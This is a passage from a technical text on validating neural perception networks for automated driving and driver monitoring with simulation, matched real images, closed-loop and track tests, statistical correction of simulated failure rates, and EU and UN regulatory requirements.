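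To correct for this, the tester weights the failure rates by 0.05 inside and 0.95 outside. The real failure rate is 30 per cent inside and 4 per cent outside, or 5.3 per cent overall (0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 4). The rate of real failures that also occurred in simulation is 22.5 per cent inside and 1.5 per cent outside, or 2.55 per cent overall. Therefore, only 48 per cent of the real failures in the tested conditions also occurred in simulation (2.55 / 5.3).

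The 20 missed failures outside the region are the most informative images in the set. The tester should first check their labels, then look for what they have in common, using a clustering method if there are many. If most of them show lamp reflections on glasses, for example, the tester should add glasses to the simulator before repeating the sweep. If the simulator cannot render a condition, the nearest rendering is not a true match, so the tester should report images with that condition separately.

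Some images produce no gaze estimate. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) deals with periods when the tracker loses track of the driver's head and returns no valid measurement. A script that skips these images would remove some of the hardest cases from the test. The tester should decide in advance whether a missing estimate counts as a failure, and apply the same rule to the real and simulated images.

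## Testing the network inside a driving loop

Matched pairs show failures one image at a time. In a closed loop, where the network's outputs affect how the car moves, a series of small errors can take the car out of its lane, even though a single badly wrong output may not affect the drive.

### When errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose a network steers a car at 30 km/h, using 20 images per second. If it alternates between steering 2 degrees too far left on one image and 2 degrees too far right on the next, the car is about 6 centimetres off course after 2.7 seconds, or 22.5 metres. If it instead steers a steady 0.6 degrees too far left and nothing corrects it, the car ends up about a metre off course over the same distance. (Both figures assume 2.7 metres between the axles and no tyre slip.) An offline test would score the dangerous case as better, with an average error of 0.6 degrees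 against 2 for the harmless one, because the usual average ignores the direction of each error.

The network may also correct its own mistakes by steering back after the car drifts. But recordings of human driving contain few images taken from half a metre off centre, so a network trained on them may be least reliable when it has to recover.

The effect of a detector's error depends mainly on how long it lasts. Software that tracks a pedestrian from image to image can usually compensate for one missed detection, but if the detector misses the pedestrian for a full second, a car at 30 km/h travels 8.3 metres in that time.

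Timing also matters for cabin-camera networks, although they do not steer. If the warning software restarted its 3.5-second count whenever the network placed the driver's gaze outside the zone in a single image, one error after 3.4 seconds would delay the warning to 6.9 seconds. A tester can find such faults with recorded or simulated sequences, because the network's output does not affect where the driver looks until the warning sounds.

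### Ninety scenarios with and without the loop

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how often offline and closed-loop tests disagree. They tested three published networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which turn camera images directly into a steering angle. They ran the tests in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, on 90 scenarios that together covered every combination of values for any two of 32 attributes, such as road shape, weather and buildings.

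In the offline test, the simulator drove the car along the road, and the researchers compared the network's steering angle for each image with the angle the road required. The network failed if its average error was 2.5 degrees or more. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car, and it failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of the lane.

| Network | Passed both tests | Passed offline, failed in the loop | Failed offline, passed in the loop | Failed both tests |
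|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests gave conflicting results in 46 per cent of the scenarios for Autumn, 63 per cent for Chauffeur and 60 per cent for Komanda. Across all three networks, the offline test detected only 74 of the 224 closed-loop failures (33 per cent). In one scenario, the error on every image was below one degree, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

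Only two scenarios failed offline but passed in the loop. Both passed by a small margin, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that they would have failed on a longer road. They conclude that large offline errors lead to failures in the loop. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the networks failed 83 per cent of all closed-loop tests. Even if the offline and closed-loop results had been unrelated, about 63 of the 76 scenarios that failed offline would also have failed in the loop, compared with the 74 that did. The offline error is also an average over the whole drive, so the result doesn't show what happens after one large error on a single image.

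The offline limit was lenient as well. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees on the basis that an error of that size would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is true of a car travelling straight but 2.5 degrees off course. If the wheels are held 2.5 degrees off, the car keeps turning and would end up about four metres to the side. A stricter limit would have caught more of the failures, although the researchers report that halving theirs did not change their conclusion.

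A closed-loop scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate, so the researchers also looked for conditions in which offline testing would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting when the two kinds of test would agree was right only 71 per cent of the time, so a tester could not safely use it to skip closed-loop tests.

All these drives took place in a simulator. The only real data were dashboard camera recordings, which the researchers matched with simulated drives that had similar steering angles. The networks' average errors on real and simulated images differed by about 0.7 degrees for Autumn, 0.6 for Komanda and 2 for Chauffeur. Ul Haq and colleagues consider this close enough to use simulated images in place of real ones. But the difference for Chauffeur is large, given that its average error on the real recordings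 was only about 1.4 degrees.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated scenarios with a full-size car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, whose neural networks detect obstacles in laser scanner data. In every scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The tester sets when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they wait.

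The researchers first simulated 1,294 random combinations in a digital copy of the site. They called a run unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre, which happened in 2 per cent of cases. They then chose two unsafe scenarios, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two clearly safe ones. On the track, a dummy on a motor-driven platform played the pedestrian.

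| Scenario in simulation | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
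| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 track runs of the other scenarios were safe. In the exception, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The Wilson interval for the rate of unsafe runs is 31 to 86 per cent for the first group and 1 to 30 per cent for the second. The true uncertainty is larger because the eight runs in the first group covered only two scenarios, both with the same junction and pedestrian.

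Distance between centres is a crude measure of danger. The car hit the dummy in a run where the smallest distance was 2.06 metres, but not in the run where it was 1.58 metres. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, while its side is only 0.95 metres away, so a pedestrian two metres from the centre may be touching the bumper or standing a metre from the door. Measuring from the surface of the car would avoid this problem.

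According to Apollo's logs, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second in the run that ended in a collision. In another unsafe run it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the other four it kept switching between giving way and going first. Perception was therefore the likely cause of only one of the six unsafe runs. A closed-loop test measures how all the software performs together, so judging the perception network requires checking its outputs in every unsafe run.

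Some of the differences came from the track equipment. The dummy could not start automatically at the right moment, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. The researchers also left out a second group of simulated failures that the equipment could not easily reproduce, so nobody knows whether those failures would happen outside the simulator. Track experiments are so small because they take a lot of work. Setting up this one took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

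### A small car and its simulated twin

Small cars make hundreds of physical runs affordable. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car, on an 11-metre indoor track and in a simulated copy. They trained three lane-keeping networks twice each, once on simulated images and once on real ones. All six resulting networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track in the environment their training images came from.

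On these laps, the steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two worlds, but the car's position in the lane was not. The real car's path had sharper angles and more frequent corrections. Someone who compared only the networks' outputs would have missed this difference. (The researchers estimated the real car's position from its camera images, using a network trained on translated simulator images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.)

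The researchers then altered the images while the car was driving, with 19 effects such as blur, fog and noise at five strengths each. They ran each combination for one lap in simulation and one in reality. The networks failed on 69 per cent of the simulated laps and 72 per cent of the real ones. The researchers scored each failure by where the car left the track and whether it recovered. Despite the similar failure rates, the score was the same in only 165 of the 285 pairs of laps (58 per cent). It was worse in reality in 76 pairs and worse in simulation in 44. The car left the track and did not recover on 191 real laps, compared with 152 simulated ones.

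The difference reversed with image patterns calculated to mislead the network. The result was worse in simulation in 16 of 36 pairs and worse in reality in none. Stocco and colleagues suggest that clean simulated images are easier to manipulate than noisy real ones.

The networks passed 86 test conditions in simulation but failed 25 of them (29 per cent) on the real track. The researchers tried to predict which ones by measuring the network's uncertainty in the simulated laps. They ran each image through the network many times with random neurons switched off, and measured how much the steering angle varied. Real-track tests of only the 42 conditions with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 failures. They would have missed four of the 21 severe failures, or 19 per cent. The paper gives this figure as 5 per cent, which is a share of all 86 conditions.

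The main weakness of the study is that the real and simulated cars used different networks. When a condition caused a failure only in the real car, the simulator may have been too easy, or training on real images may have produced a weaker network. The real car also drove at no more than 5 km/h, without traffic, and drove badly when its battery voltage fell below 11.8 volts. Some of these physical effects have no equivalent in a full-size car.

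### Four ways to test the same small car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the same driving software in simulation and reality, and added two kinds of test in between:

| Test mode | Motion of the car | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
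| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects added |
| Real-world test | Real | Real |

In the two middle modes, cameras around the room locate the real car about 100 times per second, and the simulator moves its virtual car to the same position. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the simulator renders everything the car would see from there. In mixed reality, it renders only the chosen objects, which a program lays over the real camera image. The program also combines real and virtual depth readings, keeping the nearer surface at each pixel. The real car can then run into a virtual obstacle without damage.

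The researchers tested two systems on a small indoor car. The end-to-end system is a version of DAVE-2, trained on real images to turn a camera image directly into driving commands. The modular system groups the points from a depth sensor into obstacles, and separate programs plan a path around them and follow it. Because it groups the points with a fixed clustering method, its results show how simulated sensor data affects a test, but not how a neural network would react to that data.

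The easy scenario had two obstacles on straight sections, and neither system failed it in any mode. In the hard scenario, one obstacle stood on a bend and the other just after it. A third scenario used a different track in a new room. The table gives the number of failed runs:

| System and scenario | Real world | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
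| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The end-to-end system failed every simulated run of the hard scenario but none of the real ones. The failures persisted when a real car replaced the simulated motion but disappeared when real images replaced the simulated ones, so the rendered images must have caused them. In the new room, the system passed every simulated run and failed every real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulated room lacked the visual changes that confused the network in the real one. Because the simulator produced failures that did not occur in reality in one room and missed real failures in the other, no single correction factor could fix its results.

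Pure simulation missed all of the modular system's failures. To find out why, the researchers bypassed its perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then had no failures in eight real runs and eight simulated ones. The planning and control software had not changed, so the failures had come from perception. The difference between the simulated and real paths also shrank, from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. On the real track, the depth sensor had detected obstacles too late, while the simulated sensor was close to ideal. Testers can use the same check with a neural network wherever the track can supply true positions.

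With so few runs, some of these differences could be due to chance. If the modular system's true failure rate were the same in simulation and reality, results as uneven as 4 of 8 and 0 of 8 would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for 3 of 3 and 0 of 3, and 0.8 per cent for 5 of 5 and 0 of 5, so the evidence is strongest for the end-to-end difference in the hard scenario. The true failure rates in mixed reality and the real world could still differ despite the exact match, because the Wilson interval for 4 failures in 8 runs goes from 22 to 78 per cent.

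Mixed-reality testing still needs the real car, the track and a tracking system. The tester can add virtual obstacles but cannot simulate a different sun position, because the image keeps the room's real lighting. Virtual objects may also appear in the wrong place. A single virtual obstacle straight ahead at 1.2 metres overlapped its real counterpart with an intersection over union of 0.90, but the overlap was only 0.29 for two obstacles placed to the sides at 1.6 metres.

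The motion of a simulated car needs checking too. In this simulator, the car's left turns had a radius of 0.98 metres, compared with 1.79 metres for the real car, although its right turns were much closer. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that their small car and simple graphics may have made the reality gap larger than it would be with a full-size car and an industrial simulator. They expect the same kinds of problem in the larger setup, to a different degree.

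### Noisy patches on a robot's camera

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illarramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot whose network turns camera images into a speed and a turning rate. They searched for patterns of up to ten small noisy patches that disturb the steering when laid over every image. From 600 patterns tried in simulation, they chose 30 that made the simulated robot leave its track and 30 that did not. They ran each of these 60 patterns twice in simulation and once on the real robot to compare the results.

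The real robot failed on 43 of the 60 patterns. The paper compares each real run with two simulated runs, so 86 simulated runs used a pattern that made the real robot fail. Of these, 58 also failed (67 per cent) and 28 passed. In all, 61 simulated runs failed, so 58 of the 61 simulated failures (95 per cent) matched a real one. The paper describes the 28 passes as 28 missed patterns, but a pattern could pass in both of its simulated runs, so the simulation missed between 14 and 28 patterns at least once.

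A pass in simulation was very weak evidence that the real robot would pass, because 28 of the 59 passes (47 per cent) involved patterns that made the real robot fail. As in the *3DB* experiment, the figure of 67 per cent also depends on how many of the chosen tests failed in simulation. If 5 per cent of the patterns had failed in simulation, with the same error rates, the figure would be only about 10 per cent.

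The two tracks also had different shapes, with the simulated one a large oval with long straights and the real one a U with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues say this is why the real robot left the track sooner. They attribute the missed failures to other causes, such as sensor noise, friction and lighting, but the tighter turns could also explain those failures. The 67 per cent therefore measures the combined effect of a different track and an imperfect simulator.

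### Repeating the same run

Before running a real test, a tester can check whether repeated simulations give the same result. Fremont and colleagues took four of their track runs, measured when and how the dummy had moved, and simulated each run five times with those values. They compared the paths using a measure that counts a difference of one metre or one second at the worst point as 1. Depending on the run, the average distance was 1.1 to 3.7 between two simulations and 5.1 to 10.9 between the simulations and the track run. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation between simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

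Timing is a common cause of differences between repeated runs. If the simulator keeps running while the network is calculating, a slow calculation delays the steering command by one image. The tester can make the simulator wait for each output, which makes runs easier to repeat. But a real car keeps moving while the network calculates, so the effect of delays needs a separate test.

If a scenario fails in 30 per cent of runs, a single run will pass 70 per cent of the time, five runs will all pass 17 per cent of the time, and ten runs will all pass 3 per cent of the time. It is therefore better to record how many runs failed than a single pass or fail. Single runs can also mislead when comparing simulation with reality. If a scenario fails half the time in both, one run of each will agree only half the time, even with a perfect simulator. *Mind the Gap!* compared one real lap with one simulated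 lap for each condition, so some of its mismatches may be chance.

Repeating a simulated test cannot reveal an error that the simulator introduces in every run. The end-to-end system in the four-mode comparison failed all five simulated runs of the hard scenario, and a tester would have had no reason to doubt such a consistent result.

### Running a scenario in several simulators

A second simulator can expose some errors of this kind. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) describe a 70-metre road with three bends. The same lane-keeping network stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

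MultiSim is a search method that runs each new road in more than one simulator. It gives priority to roads on which the car comes close to failing in all of them, and less priority to roads on which the simulators give different results. Its developers call a failure valid if it does not depend on the simulator. On average, 70 per cent of the failures that MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65 per cent for a method that searches in each simulator separately and then combines the results, and 47 per cent for a search in a single simulator. Running every road twice takes longer, so the developers also trained a classifier to predict which roads will give different results, so that the search can skip them.

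The word "valid" depends on Sorokin and colleagues' stated assumption that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect of the driving system. But simulators can share faults. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine, and a network trained on real photographs may fail in any simulator whose images look too artificial.

Suppose each of three simulators wrongly shows a failure in 10 per cent of the scenarios that a real car would pass. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in only 0.1 per cent of those scenarios. If half of each simulator's false alarms came from a fault that all three share, the figure would be at least 5 per cent.

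Agreement on a pass has the same weakness. Three simulators with near-ideal depth sensors would probably all have passed the modular system that failed half its real runs. A failure that appears in only one simulator may also be real, if only that simulator models the cause, such as glare from a wet road. Testers should therefore keep these failures on the list for the test track.

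## What simulated results can support in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a product is safe enough for its intended use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of new UN rules, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its distraction warning works for drivers who wear glasses. The evidence could be a test with 50 such drivers, and the argument would explain why those 50 represent the rest.

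Whether simulated images are good evidence depends on the claim they are meant to support. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that finding failures, comparing versions, deciding on a pass or fail, and estimating risk on the road each require different evidence.

### Three claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Simulated evidence | Real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network fails under this condition | Failures on new images from the region | A few matching real images on which it also fails |
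| Version B fails less often than version A | Both versions run on the same random images | Both versions run on the matching real images |
| The failure rate in use is below a limit | A random sample weighted by exposure | Enough random matched pairs to limit the rate of missed failures |

The first claim is the easiest to support because it needs only examples. It does not matter whether a sweep or a search found the region. If the network also fails for four of ten real drivers under the same condition, the manufacturer knows the problem is real, even though the exact rate is uncertain. The opposite claim, that the network does not fail under this condition, is much harder to support because it puts an upper bound on a failure rate, so it needs the same evidence as the third claim.

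To compare two versions, the tester should run both on the same images. Suppose version A fails on 400 of 10,000 random images and version B on 340. Both fail on 250 images, only A fails on 150, and only B on 90. B's failure rate is 0.6 percentage points lower, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. If each version had processed its own 10,000 images, the interval would have been wider, about 0.1 to 1.1, because of chance differences between the two sets.

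This result shows only that B is better in the simulator. If engineers retrained B on images from the same simulator, the improvement may not carry over to real drivers. B can also be better on average but worse in one important condition. The tester should look at the 90 images on which only B fails. If 60 of them show drivers in sunglasses, B has a new problem with sunglasses.

People usually have the third claim in mind when they ask whether a system is safe. Supporting it requires data on how often each condition occurs, and real images to check the simulated failure rate.

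### Weighting failure rates by exposure

To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester multiplies the failure rate in each group of conditions by its exposure and adds the results. In this invented example, the first row has the failure rate of the worst cell in the earlier yaw and lighting sweep:

| Condition | Exposure | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned far, light from the side | 0.5% | 41% | 0.2 points |
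| Head turned slightly | 20% | 3% | 0.6 points |
| Everything else | 79.5% | 1% | 0.8 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **1.6%** |

The slight head turns cause three times as many failures as the extreme ones, although their failure rate is far lower. Halving the failure rate for slight turns would lower the overall rate by 0.3 points, while eliminating every failure for extreme turns would lower it by only 0.2.

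Exposure is often less certain than the failure rate. The tester can measure a failure rate more precisely by rendering more images, but only records of real driving show how often drivers turn their heads in side light. Customers' cars are a poor source of such records for privacy reasons, so the manufacturer needs recordings from drivers who have agreed to take part, on varied routes and at different times of day and year.

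Multiplying the exposures of single factors can also give the wrong estimate of how often they occur together. Suppose drivers turn their heads far to the side 5 per cent of the time, and the light comes from the side 10 per cent of the time. If the two are unrelated, they occur together 0.5 per cent of the time. But if half of the large head turns happen in side light, the combination occurs 2.5 per cent of the time and adds 1.0 point to the overall failure rate instead of 0.2. The tester should therefore measure directly how often the combination occurs.

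The failure rate in the claim also needs a stated unit, such as images or glances. At 20 images per second, a glance of 3.5 seconds produces 70 images. If the network failed on 1.6 per cent of images and the errors were independent, about 68 per cent of such glances would contain at least one error, but the warning software could ignore most of these errors. If the errors came in long runs, fewer glances would contain one, but the system might miss some of those glances completely. A failure rate per image therefore does not show how many warnings the system would miss, which has to be measured by testing on image sequences.

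### Why severity matters too

Exposure shows which failures are common, but some common failures do little harm. In the example, suppose that half of the failures at extreme head turns make the system miss a distracted driver, but only one in 20 at slight turns does, because the others only place the gaze at the wrong point on the windscreen. Extreme turns then cause missed distraction in 0.10 per cent of all images (half of 0.205), compared with 0.03 per cent for slight turns. This makes extreme turns the more urgent problem, although they cause fewer failures.

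The harm from a missed distraction depends on the situation. A driver who looks away for four seconds travels about 22 metres at 20 km/h and 144 metres at 130 km/h. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, combines exposure, severity and controllability (how well the people involved could avoid the harm). A tester can use the same three factors to rank failure regions, but tests on single images don't measure any of them, so the manufacturer has to estimate them from accident data, driving studies and closed-loop tests.

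### Correcting a simulated failure rate with real images

A small set of matched pairs can correct the failure rate from a much larger simulated sample. In the earlier table of 1,000 random pairs, the network failed on 5.0 per cent of the real images and 3.8 per cent of the simulated ones. Suppose the tester renders another 100,000 simulated images from the same distribution, and the network fails on 4.0 per cent of them. The pairs show that the simulated rate is 1.2 percentage points too low, so the tester adds that difference:

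corrected rate = S_N + (R_n − S_n) = 4.0 + (5.0 − 3.8) = 5.2 per cent

Here S_N is the simulated failure rate in the large sample, and R_n and S_n are the real and simulated failure rates in the pairs. Both samples come from the same distribution, so S_N and S_n are equal on average and cancel out. The corrected rate therefore equals the true real-world failure rate on average, however poor the simulator is.

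The correction is useful because it makes the estimate more precise. Each pair contributes the difference between its two results, counting a failure as 1 and a correct output as 0. That difference is +1 in the 20 missed failures, −1 in the 8 simulated-only failures and 0 in the other 972 pairs. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.028 − 0.012², or 0.0279. The squared standard error of the corrected rate is

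Var(R − S)/n + Var(S)/N = 0.0279/1,000 + 0.0384/100,000

where R and S are the real and simulated results, n is the number of pairs and N is the size of the large sample. This gives a standard error of 0.53 percentage points. The real images alone give √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.69 points. To reach 0.53 without the simulator, the tester would need about 1,680 real images instead of 1,000.

Statisticians call this method control variates. Prediction-powered inference, a more recent method that combines a few measurements with many model predictions, uses the same formula. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite Sim2Val, which applies control variates to paired measurements from driving tests to improve estimates of real-world performance. They caution that such methods depend on explicit assumptions and do not give simulation results a general confidence score.

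The general form of the method multiplies the adjustment by a factor β:

corrected rate = R_n + β(S_N − S_n)

Setting β = 1 gives the formula above. When the simulated sample is very large, the best β is the covariance of the real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones. In the example, that is 0.0281/0.0366, or 0.77, which changes the estimate to 5.15 per cent and the standard error to 0.51 percentage points. Compared with using real images alone, the variance falls by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated failures. Here ρ is 0.67, so the reduction is about 45 per cent.

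If real and simulated failures were uncorrelated, only about two of the 1,000 pairs would fail in both, instead of 30. The best β would then be zero, so the estimate would use only the real images and have a standard error of 0.69. Using β = 1 would raise the standard error to 0.92. The tester should therefore calculate the correlation before using the correction.

Adding more simulated images soon stops reducing the standard error noticeably. It would still be 0.53 points after rounding if a million images were used instead of 100,000, but doubling the number of pairs from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce it to 0.38.

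The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If they come from 50 drivers with 20 images each, and results for the same driver have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.53 to about 0.90 points. Both samples must come from the conditions the claim covers. A claim about use requires images drawn in proportion to exposure, or weighted to match it, which rules out images from a search.

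For very rare failures, the number of pairs limits what the manufacturer can claim. Suppose the network passes all 100,000 simulated images and the 1,000 pairs contain no failures of any kind. By the rule of three, the true rate of missed failures and the real failure rate could each still be as high as 0.3 per cent. Rendering a million more images would not lower that upper bound. To claim a rate below 0.01 per cent this way, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent pairs without a missed failure.

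### What EU law asks of a simulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains detailed rules on simulated evidence. It applies to fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, and not to driver monitoring or driver assistance, but the questions it covers are useful for those systems too.

Manufacturers have to demonstrate five properties of a simulation: its capability, its accuracy compared with real data, the correctness of its data and algorithms, its usability (the training and experience its users need), and its fitness for the vehicle and its operating conditions. The result determines the conditions for which the manufacturer may use the simulation as evidence.

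The rules on credibility don't specify how closely simulated and real results must match, so the manufacturer chooses a tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. A poorly chosen measure can make a simulation look better than it is. In the matched pairs, the real and simulated failure rates differ by 1.2 percentage points, which would satisfy a tolerance of two points, but the simulation missed 20 of the 50 real failures. A manufacturer that relies on simulated passes should therefore also set a limit on missed failures.

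The scenarios used to validate a simulation must be varied enough to show that it will perform the same way in other scenarios. This is difficult. In the small-car experiment with four test modes, the same simulator produced false alarms in one room and missed real failures in another.

Manufacturers must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs, parameters and structure, calculate its effect on the results, and add safety margins where necessary. Suppose the gaze network's failure rate must not exceed 6 per cent. The corrected estimate is 5.2 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval, assuming independent pairs, runs from 4.2 to 6.2 per cent, so the manufacturer has not yet shown that the network meets the limit.

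The manufacturer must also keep every version of the simulation software that produced data for certification, and be able to trace each result to its set-up. If a model uses random numbers, its runs must be exactly repeatable. The manufacturer documents all of this in a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority examines. The authority may also carry out its own physical tests.

The depth of the assessment depends on how much the simulated results influence the automated driving system and how seriously an error could injure someone. A tool that only helps engineers choose track tests may need less scrutiny than one whose results replace those tests. The European Commission (2026) has since amended the annex containing these rules and added requirements for automated valet parking, so manufacturers should work from the consolidated text.

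After approval, manufacturers must report every year on how the vehicles perform in use and show that the results are consistent with the earlier safety assessment. They may then discover failures that the assessment missed, if the vehicles record them.

### The new UN regulation and the ISO standards

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the UN regulation as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Connected Automated Driving expected it to enter into force about a month after adoption (*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*).

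Manufacturers must submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, an account of the January draft, they must also show that their test methods are credible. This applies to track and road tests as well as simulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a June proposal for the parallel global technical regulation that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

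GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026) lists draft guidance that a UN working party was due to receive in September 2026. A UN workshop has also discussed whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants left several issues open, including credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins. In the meantime, manufacturers can consult the appendix on virtual testing toolchains in technical guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre.

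Two ISO documents address the hazards of perception errors. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault in the hardware or software, such as when a camera network misses a pedestrian in low sun. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A simulator sweep or search can reveal an unknown hazardous scenario, and engineers can then reduce its risk. But a search that finds no such scenarios does not show that few remain. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data that developers use to train and test it.

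### Rules for driver monitoring

Simulated faces have a smaller role in approving driver monitoring, because the EU rules on distraction warnings require tests with human drivers. Simulated images can still help the manufacturer choose difficult conditions for those tests or find failures before the official check.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, has a protocol for virtual tests of driving systems. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that it combines a check of the simulation model with physical tests, and permits idealised perception. The driving software may then receive the correct position of an obstacle without a network having to find it in an image. A result obtained this way can support a claim about braking or steering, but not about the camera network. In driver monitoring, the camera network is the main thing that needs testing, so this kind of virtual test would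 help little.

### How companies decide that they have tested enough

Practitioners have no agreed rule for when the evidence is sufficient. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees decide using requirements, measured performance, mileage targets and engineering experience, and time and money also affect how much they test. One uses formal diagrams to connect claims with evidence but still finds it hard to define "safe enough" at the top of the diagram.

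The interviewees judged a simulator by how well it suited its purpose. A simulator good enough for testing route planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are difficult and expensive to reproduce. Several interviewees described ways to add scenarios from road data or generate new ones, but none reported an established method for deciding whether the scenarios were realistic or varied enough.

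One problem from the interviews is that engineers often compress a network to run on the car's processor, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, and the compressed network may behave differently from the original. Running 100,000 images through the original network therefore produces evidence about software that may never reach a car. The test should use the compressed version, preferably on the same type of processor as the car's.

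Song and colleagues group the problems into 13 challenges, but nine interviews can't show how common each challenge is. Seven of the nine interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. The study also relies on what the interviewees said about their work, without independently inspecting the tests.

### What 235 studies of the reality gap measure

Published research has concentrated on making simulations more realistic. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues examined, 179 try to reduce the reality gap, and 222 report some way of measuring the gap or checking the method. The survey sorts the main measures into four families:

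| What the study measures | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Behaviour of the driving system | 96 |
| Vehicle motion and controls | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies (26 per cent) use measures from at least two families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Even these studies do not necessarily show that one difference caused another. A study might report that its images became more realistic and that the car crashed less often, without testing whether the first change caused the second. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not collect enough information to count the studies that established such a link.

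For a safety case, the most useful result is how often a test passes in simulation but fails in reality. Only eight studies report a pass/fail rate or how often a person or safety system had to take over from the driving software. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new sets of paired tests that report all four combinations of simulated and real results and separate routine cases from those near the pass limit.

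These numbers describe peer-reviewed publications in English since 2018, so they are weak evidence of what companies do internally. Outsiders often cannot check the published results, because 188 of the 235 studies (80 per cent) report no public code, data or other test material.

### What a test report should state

An outsider should be able to work out what the manufacturer tested, repeat the calculations and see which conditions are missing. The entries below are invented and continue the gaze example:

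| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The gaze error exceeds 5 degrees on less than 8 per cent of images in the listed conditions |
| Network | Version 4.2, compressed for the car's processor |
| Simulator | Software version, camera model, face models and random seeds |
| Conditions | Range of each parameter, rules for excluding images and number removed |
| Labels and failure criterion | Definition of gaze direction, 5-degree limit, and failure counts at 4 and 6 degrees |
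| Sampling | 100,000 images drawn at random in proportion to exposure, with none from a search |
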